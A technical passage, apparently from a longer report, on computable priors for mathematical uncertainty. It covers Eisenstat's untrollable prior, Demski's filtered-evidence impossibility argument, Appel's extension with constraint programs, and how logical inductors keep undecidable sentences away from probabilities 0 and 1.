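The limit, which the post does not identify, is the probability that the process keeps x if it starts with *all* the theorems of PA in place. This follows from the same comparison of draws. A sentence propositionally contradicts the theorems of PA exactly when PA refutes it, so this process discards whatever is inconsistent with PA. It is Demski's 2012 process with PA as its starting axioms. Demski's original program approached these probabilities by searching longer and longer for contradictions, while Eisenstat's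 reasoner approaches them by conditioning a computable prior on theorems as they arrive.

The limit is not computable, since no PA-coherent assignment is. It satisfies the same bounds as the probabilities that converge to it, so an undecidable x has a limiting probability of at least μ(x) and at most 1 − μ(not x). For a reasoner with this prior, the probability that PA is consistent therefore converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, and the value is the same for every proof order that includes all the theorems.

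### Sentences with very little weight

The bounds are weaker for sentences with lower weights, and they allow the probability of a sentence with very low weight to swing across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Because the weights of all sentences add up to 1, at most a hundred sentences can weigh 1% or more, and at most a thousand can weigh 0.1% or more. For any positive threshold, however low, all but finitely many sentences weigh less.

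Another calculation made for this report shows that such swings can happen. Suppose x and "not x" each weigh one in a million, while ten true sums and their negations each weigh 0.01. The troll shows that x implies each of the ten sums. The process will almost certainly draw each sum or its negation before it draws x or "not x". x survives only if the process draws all ten sums rather than their negations, which has probability 1/1024, and x then has an even chance against "not x". The probability of x therefore falls from 1/2 to about 1/2048. Plain conditioning lowered it to 1/1025 in the original example, so for this sentence Eisenstat's prior gives no protection against the first ten steps. The lower bound of one in a million still holds but is too low to matter.

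The troll can then print the ten sums, which returns x to 1/2, and use ten other sums of similar weight to raise it to about 2047/2048. Convergence means that the large swings eventually end, but there may be very many of them. If nearly all the weight is spread thinly over sums and their negations, the troll can lower this x to 1% and let it recover about five thousand times before the weight runs out.

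Sentences that seem to belong together can also get very different weights. μ can give substantial weight to only a few of the infinitely many consistency statements in the chain of theories that starts from PA, and the choice of which few is arbitrary. A mathematician would probably want to treat them all alike.

Part of this problem would affect any coherent reasoner, even one with unlimited computing power. If u is an undecidable sentence, adding it to PA gives a theory with undecidable sentences of its own. Let v be one of them. Then "u and v", "u and not v" and "not u" are three undecidable sentences, of which exactly one is true. Repeating the split gives a thousand such sentences. Their probabilities must add up to 1 in any PA-coherent assignment, so at least one of them has probability 1/1000 or less. No coherent method can therefore keep the probability of every undecidable sentence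 above the same positive level, so the lower bound has to depend on the sentence. This argument, also derived here, explains why some limits have to be low. It doesn't justify the swings in probability before those limits, since an ideal reasoner would hold the low probability from the start.

The reasoner's designer can also choose μ to protect particular sentences. Giving twenty important conjectures and their negations a weight of 2% each uses 80% of the total and keeps each conjecture's probability between 2% and 98% until it is settled. Protecting more conjectures weakens the protection for each.

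Proofs of equivalence help somewhat with the sentences left off the list. If the prover shows that a long, obscure sentence x is equivalent to a short sentence z, drawing either one settles both. While both are unsettled, the probability of x is then at least μ(x) + μ(z), and the upper bound tightens in the same way. A clumsy statement of the consistency of PA therefore gets bounds at least as tight as those of the shortest one, but only after the prover shows that the two are equivalent. An undecidable sentence with no short equivalent never gets this improvement.

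The designer has to choose the weights before the reasoner sees any theorems, and the theorems then change the weights only by ruling sentences out. This keeps the lower bounds in place but prevents the reasoner from learning patterns in what it sees proved.

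## What the fixed bounds cost in learning

The fixed weights that protect Eisenstat's reasoner from trolls also mean that a long run of similar theorems moves its probabilities very little.

### A thousand confirmed cases

Let F be a property that a machine can check for any particular number, and call the sentence "every number has F" the law. Suppose the prover has shown that every number from 1 to 1,000 has F. Most people would expect 1,001 to have F too. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for repeated trials about which nothing else is known, gives a probability of 1001/1002 that it does.

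In propositional logic, the truth value of "5 has F" places no constraint on the truth value of "1,001 has F". If the weights treat "1,001 has F" and its negation alike wherever they occur, the thousand theorems leave the probability of "1,001 has F" at 1/2.

The cases can affect each other through the law, but only weakly. In an invented example, the law and its negation each have a weight of 0.1, and the remaining 0.8 is spread evenly over the first 2,000 cases and their negations. The prover has shown that the law implies each of these cases, so drawing any negated case would refute the law. The negated cases have a total weight of 0.4, which gives the law a probability of about 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 1/6. Proofs of the first thousand cases exclude half of that 0.4 and raise the law's probability to about 1/4. The next number is certain to have F if the law is true, and has about an even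 chance of having F if the law is false.

| Cases proved | Probability of the law | Next case, Eisenstat's prior | Next case, Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.17 | about 0.58 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | about 0.25 | about 0.63 | about 0.999 |
| 1,999 | about 0.5 | about 0.75 | about 0.9995 |

Each proof of a case raises the law's probability only by removing one way a later draw could have refuted the law. If an ordinary Bayesian thought each case would hold with probability 0.9 if the law were false, a thousand cases would multiply the odds of the law by more than 10^45. Eisenstat's prior rules this out, because the upper bound of 1 − μ(not x) keeps the law's probability at or below 90% until the theorems settle it.

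Demski calls the prior "dumb" for this reason. A reasoner that uses it does not believe in hidden rules and expects to be told any law directly. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* illustrates this with coloured blocks. If someone keeps revealing only blue blocks, an ordinary observer comes to expect another blue one, but this reasoner keeps its original weights for red and blue.

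### A law as the limit of its cases

At the opposite extreme, Gaifman's condition requires the probability of "every number has F" to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have F. Mercier and colleagues show that a PA-coherent assignment that meets this condition must give every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0.

The proof starts with properties that a machine can check. PA proves or refutes each case, so if all the cases hold, every finite set of them has probability 1, and so does the law that they all hold. If any case fails, the law has probability 0. The same reasoning then extends to sentences with more quantifiers, one layer of quantifiers at a time.

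Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences, so no formula can define a PA-coherent assignment that meets Gaifman's condition. Arithmetic can define the limits of a computable reasoner's probabilities whenever those limits exist, so no computable reasoner can converge to such an assignment. Such an assignment would also give the consistency of PA probability 1, because PA proves of each particular number that it does not encode a proof of 0 = 1.

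Mercier and colleagues trace this tension to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. He wanted an inductive logic that could express scientific hypotheses and assign probabilities a learning machine could use.

### Four conditions on a listener

A computable reasoner that doesn't meet Gaifman's condition might still learn more than Eisenstat's prior allows. Demski examined one such possibility in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020). Filtered evidence is evidence that someone has selected before showing it.

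The usual Bayesian remedy is to condition on having been shown a fact, not just on the fact itself. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and you have picked door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. If you condition only on there being a goat behind door 3, the other two doors each have probability 1/2. Door 2 correctly gets 2/3 when you condition on the host opening door 3, because the host had no other choice if the car was behind door 2.

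Eisenstat's reasoner applies this remedy with a very crude model of the source. Demski considers a listener with better models of a speaker, and states four conditions:

- *Rich hypothesis space*: for every set of sentences that a program can list, the listener gives positive probability to the speaker listing that set.
- *Belief in honesty*: P(x | the speaker claims x at time t) = 1, whenever the claim has positive probability. The speaker may choose what to say but never says anything false.
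- *Minimal consistency*: P(x) + P(not x) ≤ 1.
- *Computable beliefs*: the listener's probability assignment is computable.

The first condition does not require the listener to predict a speaker with more computing power. A slow speaker can repeat "1 = 1" while a long computation runs, so the listener can always work out the next claim in time. Minimal consistency is much weaker than propositional coherence, since the listener does not have to notice that "x and y" implies x.

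### Why the conditions conflict

Demski argues that no Bayesian listener can meet all four conditions:

1. A program can list the theorems of PA, so the listener gives positive probability to the speaker doing this.
2. Suppose the speaker does list them. Rival hypotheses eventually make wrong predictions, so after finitely many claims the listener is more than 50% confident that the speaker is listing the theorems of PA.
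3. If that hypothesis is right, the speaker will eventually claim every theorem. For any theorem t, the listener therefore gives more than 1/2 to "the speaker will claim t at some time".
4. Since the listener believes the speaker to be honest, it also gives t itself more than 1/2.
5. If r is refutable, then "not r" is a theorem and has a probability above 1/2. By minimal consistency, r has a probability below 1/2.
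6. Checking whether a sentence's probability is above 1/2 would now separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, so the listener's beliefs are not computable.

If the listener waits until its confidence reaches 3/4, an approximate check is enough in the last step.

Demski labels the result "Theorem(/Conjecture)" because he was unsure of the second step. The speaker could list the theorems in many orders, and the listener might give positive probability to the collection of orders but zero to each one. Then no single prediction would prevail over the others. Demski suggested also requiring positive probability for one particular order. A commenter replied that this follows if the hypotheses are programs, and Demski agreed.

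Lévy's Upward Theorem fills the gap without either assumption, although neither the post nor the comments use it. Suppose the listener gives positive prior probability to the hypothesis that the speaker lists the theorems of PA. Under that prior, if the hypothesis is true, the listener's confidence in it approaches 1 with probability 1. At least one finite run of claims must therefore raise that confidence above 3/4. The later steps need only one such run, provided that minimal consistency still holds after the listener updates on it.

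The conflict is more direct for a propositionally coherent listener. An honest speaker could list all the theorems of PA, which are true, but every computable, propositionally coherent prior gives probability zero to all of them being true together. Demski's argument extends this result to listeners that know far less logic.

Eisenstat's prior avoids this because it doesn't meet the first condition. It gives probability 1 to every sentence being settled eventually, so it gives probability zero to a speaker who lists only the theorems of PA.

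The conflict arises because it can be easy to predict each next claim even when it is impossible to predict which claims the speaker will ever make. Demski compares this to being able to tell from day to day how a friendship will go, but not whether it will end in romance.

He admits that the argument does not directly address trollability. The four conditions conflict whether or not a troll can move the listener's probabilities, so resistance to trolls is not the reason rich learning is impossible here. The argument also does not rule out an untrollable prior that learns more than Eisenstat's but has a narrower hypothesis space than the first condition requires.

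### Objections from readers

Demski considers the objection that nobody is perfectly honest. He answers that the problem remains if a listener gives perfect honesty any positive probability, because its beliefs conditional on honesty would then be uncomputable, which seems just as bad. A listener can avoid this by giving perfect honesty probability zero. Demski finds that unappealing but says he has no strong argument against it.

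One commenter asked why the listener couldn't be confident that the speaker is listing the theorems of PA while being wrong about which sentences are theorems. For example, the listener might give some theorem t only a 1% chance of ever being claimed. Demski replied that the hypothesis is a particular program. If that program ever prints t, then "the speaker will claim t" must be at least as probable as the program. Probability theory requires this even if the listener hasn't yet worked out that the program prints t.

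The commenter concluded that the difficulty comes from requiring the listener to foresee everything a program will print, and has little to do with honesty or filtering. Demski accepted much of this, but said that, as research, the result would be better presented as a negative answer to the question of whether Eisenstat's prior could be modified to learn more.

Another commenter did blame the honesty condition, because it covers everything the speaker will *ever* say. In the commenter's version of the problem, Bob asks Alice yes-or-no questions and rewards or penalises her answers, and Carol tells Alice questions together with their answers. Full honesty means that any answer Carol ever gives to one of Bob's questions is correct. Alice may have no way to compute what this implies, because Carol might give the answer in the distant future.

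A weaker condition covers only the answers that Carol gives no later than 1,000 steps after Bob asks. Alice can use this condition if she can simulate Carol that far ahead. But an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must predict everything, including Bob's behaviour, which Alice cannot simulate. The commenter therefore proposed an *incomplete hypothesis*, which predicts only some things. If Alice learns it, she correctly answers every question that Carol has already answered or will answer within the next 1,000 steps.

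Demski liked the example because "Carol's answers are correct" sounds simple, yet a bounded Bayesian cannot represent it. But he considered weakening honesty a radical departure from the standard treatment of filtered evidence. Such an agent could not conceive of perfect honesty, which he found philosophically unsatisfying and potentially worrying for AI alignment.

The commenter then changed the example so that Bob and Carol both ask questions and later reveal the right answers. Perfect honesty becomes a manageable incomplete hypothesis, under which Alice only has to remember the answers she has heard. A real-time simulation of Carol is another. Alice can learn both hypotheses, so she can answer repeated questions and all of Carol's questions, but she cannot combine them to answer a question from Bob that Carol will only answer much later.

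Demski similarly argues that an agent that uses all its computing power to predict its observations needs partial hypotheses and must tolerate some inconsistency in its beliefs. His example of partial hypotheses is the traders in logical induction, each of which can specialise in one class of sentences.

### A pool of time-limited programs

In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (1 February 2018), Alex Appel tried to enrich Eisenstat's prior. Appel started from a variant of Demski's 2012 prior, developed by Benja Fallenstein, Demski and a third researcher and presented in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty: A Modification to the Demski Prior*. The variant draws random programs that print sentences, rather than sentences themselves, so a single draw can supply an infinite list, such as PA's induction axioms.

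A program that prints a list may print x after any length of time, so no known amount of computation is enough to approximate the probability of x, a difficulty that Demski later described too. Appel therefore used programs that read a finite sequence of sentences and accept or reject it within a time limit. Such a program constrains the sequence.

For example, a reasoner can come to trust another program p by learning a constraint that rejects any sequence containing both "p prints x on input n" and "not x". It then believes x once it learns that p prints x, but it does not have to predict everything p will print. Propositional consistency is also a constraint, and Eisenstat's prior is the special case with no other constraints.

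Appel's process starts with an empty sequence of sentences, an empty pool of programs and an empty blacklist, and then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a program at random. If it is not on the blacklist, run it on every initial part of the sequence so far. Add it to the pool if it accepts them all in time, and otherwise blacklist it.
2. Draw a sentence s, with weights that make s and "not s" equally likely.
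3. Run every program in the pool on the sequence extended by s and on the sequence extended by "not s". Blacklist any program that takes too long or rejects both.
4. Compare the total weight of the programs that accept only s with that of the programs that accept only "not s". Add s with a probability equal to the first group's share of their combined weight, and otherwise add "not s". Blacklist the losing group.

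Programs that accept both sentences do not affect the last step. The pseudocode does not cover the case where both groups are empty, but a fair coin would be the natural choice. Each round adds either s or its negation, so a program can still approximate probabilities in a known time, as with Eisenstat's prior.

In the example of the thousand confirmed cases, one program might reject every sentence of the form "n does not have F". Another might do the same up to 1,000 and then reject every sentence of the form "n has F". Both have been right so far. If the first has weight 0.01, the second has weight 0.00001 and no other program affects the choice, the process adds "1,001 has F" with probability 1000/1001. When the prover shows that 1,001 does have F, only runs that blacklist the second program remain.

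Appel decided against settling such disagreements with a fair coin, because a fast enough search keeps finding new programs that fit the past theorems but disagree about the next sentence. The reasoner would then get half of the disputed sentences wrong forever. If the programs are weighted instead, each wrong prediction removes the programs that made it, and those that fit all the theorems remain. The programs' total weight is finite, so the weight behind wrong predictions must shrink towards zero.

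Appel hoped that a reasoner conditioning on theorems would eventually learn every constraint that the theorems obey and a program can check within the time limit. The reasoner could also remain uncertain about hard propositional puzzles, which Eisenstat's prior does not allow. Appel put these claims under the heading "handwaving" and did not prove them.

A limit on what the programs can do is probably unavoidable. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) proves a parallel result about learners that make choices. There, hypotheses recommend options and promise rewards, and the learner must test any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the learner expects. A learner that covers every hypothesis computable within some time bound cannot itself run within that bound, as long as it keeps facing real choices in which it expects less than the maximum reward. If it did run within the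 bound, some hypothesis could compute the learner's choice, recommend a different option and promise the maximum reward, and the learner would never test it.

### Constraints that reject both answers

A constraint can accept every sentence in a sequence as it arrives and later reject both a sentence and its negation, a fault Appel reported in an update to the post.

To avoid checking full propositional consistency, Appel had proposed a constraint that takes less computation. It rejects a sequence only if the sequence contains some premises, the statement that they imply "not s", and s itself. The constraint can therefore accept a contradictory sequence, such as a, b, "a implies not s" and "b implies s", because neither s nor "not s" has appeared. If the process then draws s, the constraint rejects s because of a and "not s" because of b, so the process blacklists the constraint and continues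 without it.

A real list of theorems never causes this failure, because PA is consistent. But the reasoner computes its probabilities from imagined continuations of the list, and many of those are inconsistent. It therefore becomes nearly certain that the constraint has held so far but will eventually stop applying. Appel wanted a reasoner that could believe such a constraint would hold forever.

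The suggested repair is to let the process stop when it can add neither sentence. The reasoner would ignore runs that stop before settling s, and rescale the probabilities of s and "not s" to sum to 1. Appel claimed that a program could still approximate the results in a known time, though with very loose bounds, and promised a proof that seems never to have appeared. The repair might also damage coherence, because the runs that settle s differ from those that settle "s and t", so the rescaled probabilities need not be consistent with each other.

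The argument for fixed bounds also no longer applies to the extension, because the pool in Appel's process can reject an unsettled x that Eisenstat's process would keep once drawn. To learn a law, the reasoner must be able to lower the probability of an exception below its original weight, and this rejection allows that. But it might also let a troll lower other probabilities by showing theorems that support a misleading constraint. Appel gives no new bound and no proof that the probabilities converge. Some programs in the pool may also respond to the order of the sentences, so the limits, if they exist, could depend on the proof order.

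Appel also noted a problem with undecidable sentences. The process assumes that x or "not x" will appear within a known number of draws, but a reasoner that believes the prover prints only theorems of PA should expect that neither will ever appear if x is undecidable. Appel did not yet see how to combine that assumption with this belief.

The inventor of the extension wrote in a comment on the illustrated version of Demski's post that it still had minor problems to fix, and no corrected version seems to have appeared since. Mercier and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there was still no fully satisfying framework for computable priors over the language of arithmetic. It remains open whether a computable prior can learn time-limited constraints from theorems and also keep the probability of every undecidable sentence within bounds for every proof order.

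## How logical inductors keep undecidable sentences away from zero and one

Logical inductors treat probabilities as market prices instead of updating them by conditioning. The one requirement in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) is that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited gains from those prices while risking only a limited amount. The paper proves from this that the price of every undecidable sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, whatever order the proofs arrive in.

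### Prices, traders and plausible worlds

The *deductive process* is a theorem prover that adds finitely many theorems of PA to a public list each day. It must be computable, and every theorem of PA must eventually appear on the list or follow by truth table from sentences that do. The order and speed are otherwise unrestricted, so a process that spends its first million days listing a troll's implications also qualifies. The standard example releases, by day n, every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

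Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%.

A *trader* is a program that outputs a formula each day. The formula uses the prices so far to determine how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. The time needed to produce the formula for day n can grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³. The formula must also be continuous, so a small enough change in a price changes the trade only slightly.

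No theorem ever settles an undecidable sentence, so a share of one never pays out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in *plausible worlds*. A plausible world labels every sentence true or false, follows the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not", and labels every theorem released so far true. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, across all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, is bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

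Suppose the price of 1 + 1 = 2 stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader that bought one share a day would gain 50 cents on each share once the process released the theorem, so it would exploit the market. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "x or z" but neither x nor z, and a trader buys ten shares of x at 20 cents and ten of z at 30 cents, for $5 in total. After the process releases "x or z", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

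### Building the market

To construct a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues first combine all the efficient traders into one. On day n, the construction takes the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders. It runs each with every whole-dollar budget and scales down any trade that could push the trader's losses past its budget in a plausible world. It then adds these traders together into a *trading firm*, giving trader k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the firm can never be down more than $2 in a plausible world.

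The next step is to find prices at which the firm cannot profit. Suppose an adjustment raises the price of each sentence the firm would buy and lowers the price of each one it would sell, by the number of shares involved but never past 0 or 1. Because the firm's trades vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. For example, if the firm buys 0.7 − p shares of x at price p, the adjustment leaves the price unchanged at 0.7, where the firm doesn't trade. At such prices, the firm buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing, so it doesn't gain in any world.

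A program can try fractions one after another until it finds some close enough to these prices that the firm gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n, and less than $1 over all time. If any efficient trader exploited the prices, the firm would too, because it contains a scaled-down copy of that trader and its other traders can lose at most $2. So no efficient trader exploits them.

### Buying low and selling high

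Suppose the price of x fell below 0.3 and rose above 0.7 infinitely often. A trader could buy one share each time the price fell below 0.3 and sell it when the price next rose above 0.7, gaining at least 40 cents per swing. Because the trader never owns more than one share, its net loss can never exceed 30 cents. Endless swings would therefore give it unlimited gains at bounded risk, which a logical inductor does not allow. The same argument applies to any two price levels, and a price that failed to converge would cross some pair of levels infinitely often, so every price converges.

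The actual trader differs only in buying and selling gradually as the price nears each level, to keep its formula continuous. The one-share limit is essential. A trader that bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 would profit from every completed swing, but it would risk more each time. Its net worth would have no lower limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

### A trader that buys as the price falls

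By the Non-Dogmatism theorem, the limiting price of a sentence x is above 0 if PA does not refute x and below 1 if PA does not prove x. Convergence alone would not guarantee this, because the price of an undecidable sentence could still approach 0.

The proof sketch uses a trader that starts with $1. It spends up to 50 cents on one share of x when the price falls below 1/2, up to 25 cents on a second share when the price falls below 1/4, and so on, always keeping enough money for another share at half the price.

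| Price of x has fallen below | Shares owned | Most it can have spent | Least net worth if x is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 1/4 | 2 | $0.75 | $1.25 |
| 1/8 | 3 | $0.875 | $2.125 |
| 1/1024 | 10 | just under $1 | just over $9 |

The trader never spends more than $1 in total. If PA does not refute x, then on every day some plausible world makes x true, and in that world each share is worth $1. If the price of x approached 0, the trader could therefore make unlimited gains while risking only $1, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out. By the same argument, the price of "not x" cannot approach 0. The limiting prices of x and "not x" add up to 1, so the price of x cannot approach 1 either.

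This argument holds for any order of the theorems. It requires only that, on every day, x is true in some plausible world, and no list of PA's theorems can rule out all such worlds unless PA refutes x. If PA does refute x, the trader's shares eventually become worthless, the trader loses at most $1, and the price can go to 0.

When x is undecidable, this trader never collects any money, so the proof depends on counting what its shares would be worth in worlds consistent with the theorems proved so far. If exploitation meant only profit from proved sentences, the reasoner could let the price of an undecidable sentence fall to 0 without being exploited.

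In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues note that it is easy to condition non-dogmatic beliefs on sentences that nobody has proved or disproved. This lets a reasoner adopt an undecidable sentence as an axiom later.

### Why the earlier attacks fail

The troll's attack works because each theorem multiplies the odds of x by a likelihood ratio set by a fixed prior, but a logical inductor doesn't have to update this way. When the troll releases "x implies y", worlds where x is true and y is false stop being plausible, but a share of x is still worth $1 in the remaining worlds where both are true. The price of x may drop for a while, but it cannot approach 0 without enriching the trader that buys shares of x as the price falls.

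The probabilities of undecidable sentences also stay away from zero and one when a troll watches the prices and chooses each theorem to release in response. The construction uses only the theorems released so far, so if the troll is a program, the troll and the reasoner together form one computable process. The results about logical inductors apply to this process as long as the troll eventually releases all of PA's theorems.

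The proof that no computable assignment is PA-coherent does not rule out logical inductors. On any one day, the prices are computable but not PA-coherent. The constructed inductor gives a price of 0 to all but finitely many sentences each day, so most theorems and their negations both have price 0. The limiting prices are PA-coherent but not computable. Incoherent limiting prices would let a trader keep making money. If the price of a theorem approached 0.9, for example, a trader could wait until the theorem was proved and then gain about 10 cents on a new share every day.

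A reasoner can still use conditioning if the probabilities it conditions also change from day to day. For example, it can run a logical inductor for pure logic, with none of PA's axioms, and each day condition that day's prices on the theorems of PA released so far. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the resulting prices form a logical inductor for PA if a program can list the first n theorems in time polynomial in n. If the list is slower, the reasoner can meet this requirement by waiting before it uses each theorem.

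*what are universal inductors again* uses this result to make one inductor work for any theory. A universal inductor assigns probabilities to infinite strings of bits, where each bit stands for a sentence. To reason about PA or set theory, it conditions on the bits for the theorems proved so far. According to *universal inductors*, the inductor is a proper probability distribution at every finite stage. If it stopped changing on some day, it would become a fixed prior, and the troll's attack could succeed from then on.

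### One lower bound for a whole theory

Non-Dogmatism covers each sentence separately, so it leaves open whether a reasoner could rule out a theory with infinitely many axioms. A reasoner for pure logic could have a language containing a symbol ∈ with no fixed meaning. The usual axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, form an infinite list of statements about ∈. If the reasoner treated these axioms as independent and gave each a probability of 1/2, it would not rule out any single axiom, but it would give probability 0 to all of them being true together.

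By the Uniform Non-Dogmatism theorem, if a program can list some sentences, and they are jointly consistent with the reasoner's theory, then their limiting probabilities are all at least some fixed ε > 0. For example, let the nth sentence be the conjunction of the first n axioms of ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, every such conjunction has a limiting probability of at least ε, so the reasoner gives positive probability to all the axioms holding together.

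The proof uses a separate trader for each whole number k. Trader k buys listed sentences only when they cost less than 1/(k + 1), and it stops after k + 1 shares, so it spends at most $1. If the limiting prices had no common lower bound above zero, every one of these traders would eventually buy all its shares. Some plausible world always makes all the listed sentences true, and in that world trader k has a profit of at least k dollars.

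A mixture of these traders gains without limit, although no single one of them does. It contains half of trader 2, a quarter of trader 8, an eighth of trader 24, and in general a fraction 2^−j of trader j·2^j. The mixture risks at most $1 in total, but its jth member can be ahead by j dollars.

The theorems of PA are another list of this kind. Let T_n again be the conjunction of the first n of them. P(T_n) falls to 0 under any computable, propositionally coherent prior, but it stays above some positive ε under the limiting prices of a logical inductor for pure logic. Under these prices, the ratio P(x and T_n) / P(T_n) therefore converges, and its limit is the same for every order of the theorems. A reasoner that started with these prices could safely condition on theorems, but no program can compute the prices exactly.

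The theorem does not give all undecidable sentences a common lower bound, because a list of all of them would contain both x and "not x" and so would not be jointly consistent.

### Lower bounds that depend on complexity

The Occam Bounds say how low the limiting price of a single sentence can be. Let κ(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a fixed universal computer, using a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another. There is a positive constant C such that every undecidable x satisfies

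C·2^(−κ(x)) ≤ limiting price of x ≤ 1 − C·2^(−κ(x)).

Because of the restriction on programs, the numbers 2^(−κ(x)) add up to at most 1 over all sentences. Trader k buys up to k + 1 shares of any sentence x that costs less than 2^(−κ(x))/(k + 1), so it spends at most 2^(−κ(x)) on x and at most $1 overall. No program can compute κ(x) in general, but a trader can improve its estimate by running more and more programs. If no constant C worked, these traders would make larger and larger gains, and the mixture from the previous proof would exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues derive Non-Dogmatism formally from this result.

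The bounds resemble Eisenstat's, with 2^(−κ(x)) in place of the sampling weight μ(x), but they can keep long sentences with a simple pattern much further from zero and one. If μ halves with each extra bit of length, a sentence a million bits long has a weight of about 2^−1,000,000. If a 300-bit program prints that sentence, its Occam bound is C·2^−300. By a standard result in algorithmic information theory, 2^(−κ(x)) is at least some positive constant times μ(x) for any computable μ. Up to a constant, the Occam bounds are therefore at least as good as the bounds from any computable weights.

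| Lower bound on an undecidable sentence x | When it holds | Is its size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| μ(x), from Eisenstat's prior | At every step | Yes |
| C·2^(−κ(x)), from the Occam Bounds | In the limit | No, because the theorem gives no value for C and κ is not computable |
| ε, from Uniform Non-Dogmatism, shared by a whole list | In the limit | No |

Eisenstat's weights must shrink towards zero along any infinite list of sentences, while Uniform Non-Dogmatism gives a jointly consistent list a single bound.

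### Learning cases without accepting the law

Eisenstat's reasoner learned little from a thousand confirmed cases of "every number has F". A logical inductor does much better. If PA proves each case, the inductor's probability for "n has F" on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs arrive long after day n.

The general law still has a limiting price below 1 if PA cannot prove it. A reply under *Updating on the observations "ϕ(n) for all 0≤n≤N", the probability of ∀nϕ(n)* gives the reason. PA's axioms also describe structures with extra "nonstandard" numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number. F may hold for every ordinary number but fail for a nonstandard one, and PA cannot rule this out. The reasoner can therefore be almost certain of every particular case but unsure of the law.

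A logical inductor can also learn from data outside mathematics. Suppose the language contains extra yes-or-no symbols that PA does not constrain, and we read them as a stream of observations. The inductor's limiting probability for any finite stretch of data is then at least a fixed fraction of its probability under the universal semimeasure, an idealised predictor that does nearly as well as every computable one. No such bound holds in the other direction, because the universal semimeasure gives probability 0 to the set of complete consistent extensions of PA, while a logical inductor gives that set positive probability.

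### Bad days and unknown waiting times

These guarantees don't constrain the prices on any particular day, and a logical inductor's prices could be nonsense for the first trillion days. The theorem on Closure under Finite Perturbations shows that a logical inductor remains one when its prices are changed on finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to 0 on day 23. If a trader exploited the altered market, a copy of that trader with the altered prices for those days written into its formulas would make the same trades in the original market. The two traders' net worths would differ by at most a fixed amount, so the copy would exploit the original market.

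No program can compute, for every sentence x and every ε > 0, a day after which the price of x stays above 1 − ε if x is a theorem. If one could, we could decide whether any sentence is a theorem, which is impossible. We would run two searches at once. One looks for a proof of x. The other looks for an ε and a day later than the one computed for that ε on which the price of x is 1 − ε or lower. The second search can succeed only if x is not a theorem, and in that case it always does, because Non-Dogmatism keeps the limiting price of x below 1.

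A calculation made for this report shows that the particular inductor Garrabrant and colleagues construct does somewhat better. The trading firm gains less than $1, and its members lose at most $2 in total, so a trader that is kth on the list and never risks more than $1 can never be ahead by more than 3·2^(k+1) dollars. The trader that buys x as its price falls gains about $1 each time the price halves, so the price can halve only about 3·2^(k+1) times.

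If this trader were tenth on the list, the price of x could not fall below about 10^−1,850 after the first few thousand days unless the theorems refuted x. A program can compute this bound, and it holds on every later day, but it is too small to be useful. The trader that buys low and sells high also limits the number of swings between 0.3 and 0.7. If it were tenth on the list, there could still be tens of thousands of swings, and the argument doesn't show when the last one happens.

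*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one answer to how an agent should assign something like probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor disproved. Mercier and colleagues (2026) do not discuss logical induction, but they criticize probabilities that a program can compute only in the limit, and this criticism applies to a logical inductor's limiting prices. They accept that statisticians rely on results about infinitely large samples, but point out that those results come with rates of convergence. They also prove that no PA-coherent assignment can be approximated from below. Such an approximation would at least let a reasoner say that a probability is no lower than some number.

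The criticism is weaker for decidable sentences, because a logical inductor can assign them accurate probabilities long before it sees a proof or disproof. An undecidable sentence has neither, and nobody can tell how close its current probability is to its limit.

### Whether the limit depends on proof order

The logical induction criterion does not determine a single set of prices, even for one deductive process. Eisenstat asked whether averaging two logical inductors always gives another. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* shows that it does not, using an inductor built to withstand traders with much more computing time. For certain sentences that an ordinary inductor prices near 1/2, this inductor prices the true ones near 1 and the false ones near 0. The average is then near 3/4 for the true sentences and near 1/4 for the false ones, so a simple trader can exploit it by buying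 the true sentences and selling the false ones.

A different construction, derived here, can give any chosen undecidable sentence x any limiting price. To make the price approach 0.9, we add one more trader to the firm. When x costs p, this trader buys 0.9 − p shares, or sells p − 0.9 shares if p is above 0.9. Setting the prices as before keeps the combined gains of the firm and the extra trader below $1. Since the firm can lose at most $2 in a plausible world, the extra trader can gain at most $3.

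Because x is undecidable, every day there is a plausible world where it is true and another where it is false. We can average the extra trader's net worth over two such worlds, with weight 0.9 on the one where x is true and 0.1 on the other. Each day's trade adds (0.9 − p)² to this average, where p is that day's price of x. The average never exceeds 3, so these squares have a finite sum and p must approach 0.9.

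The same average is never negative, so the extra trader can lose at most $27. The firm's gains therefore stay below $28, which means no efficient trader exploits these prices and they form a logical inductor.

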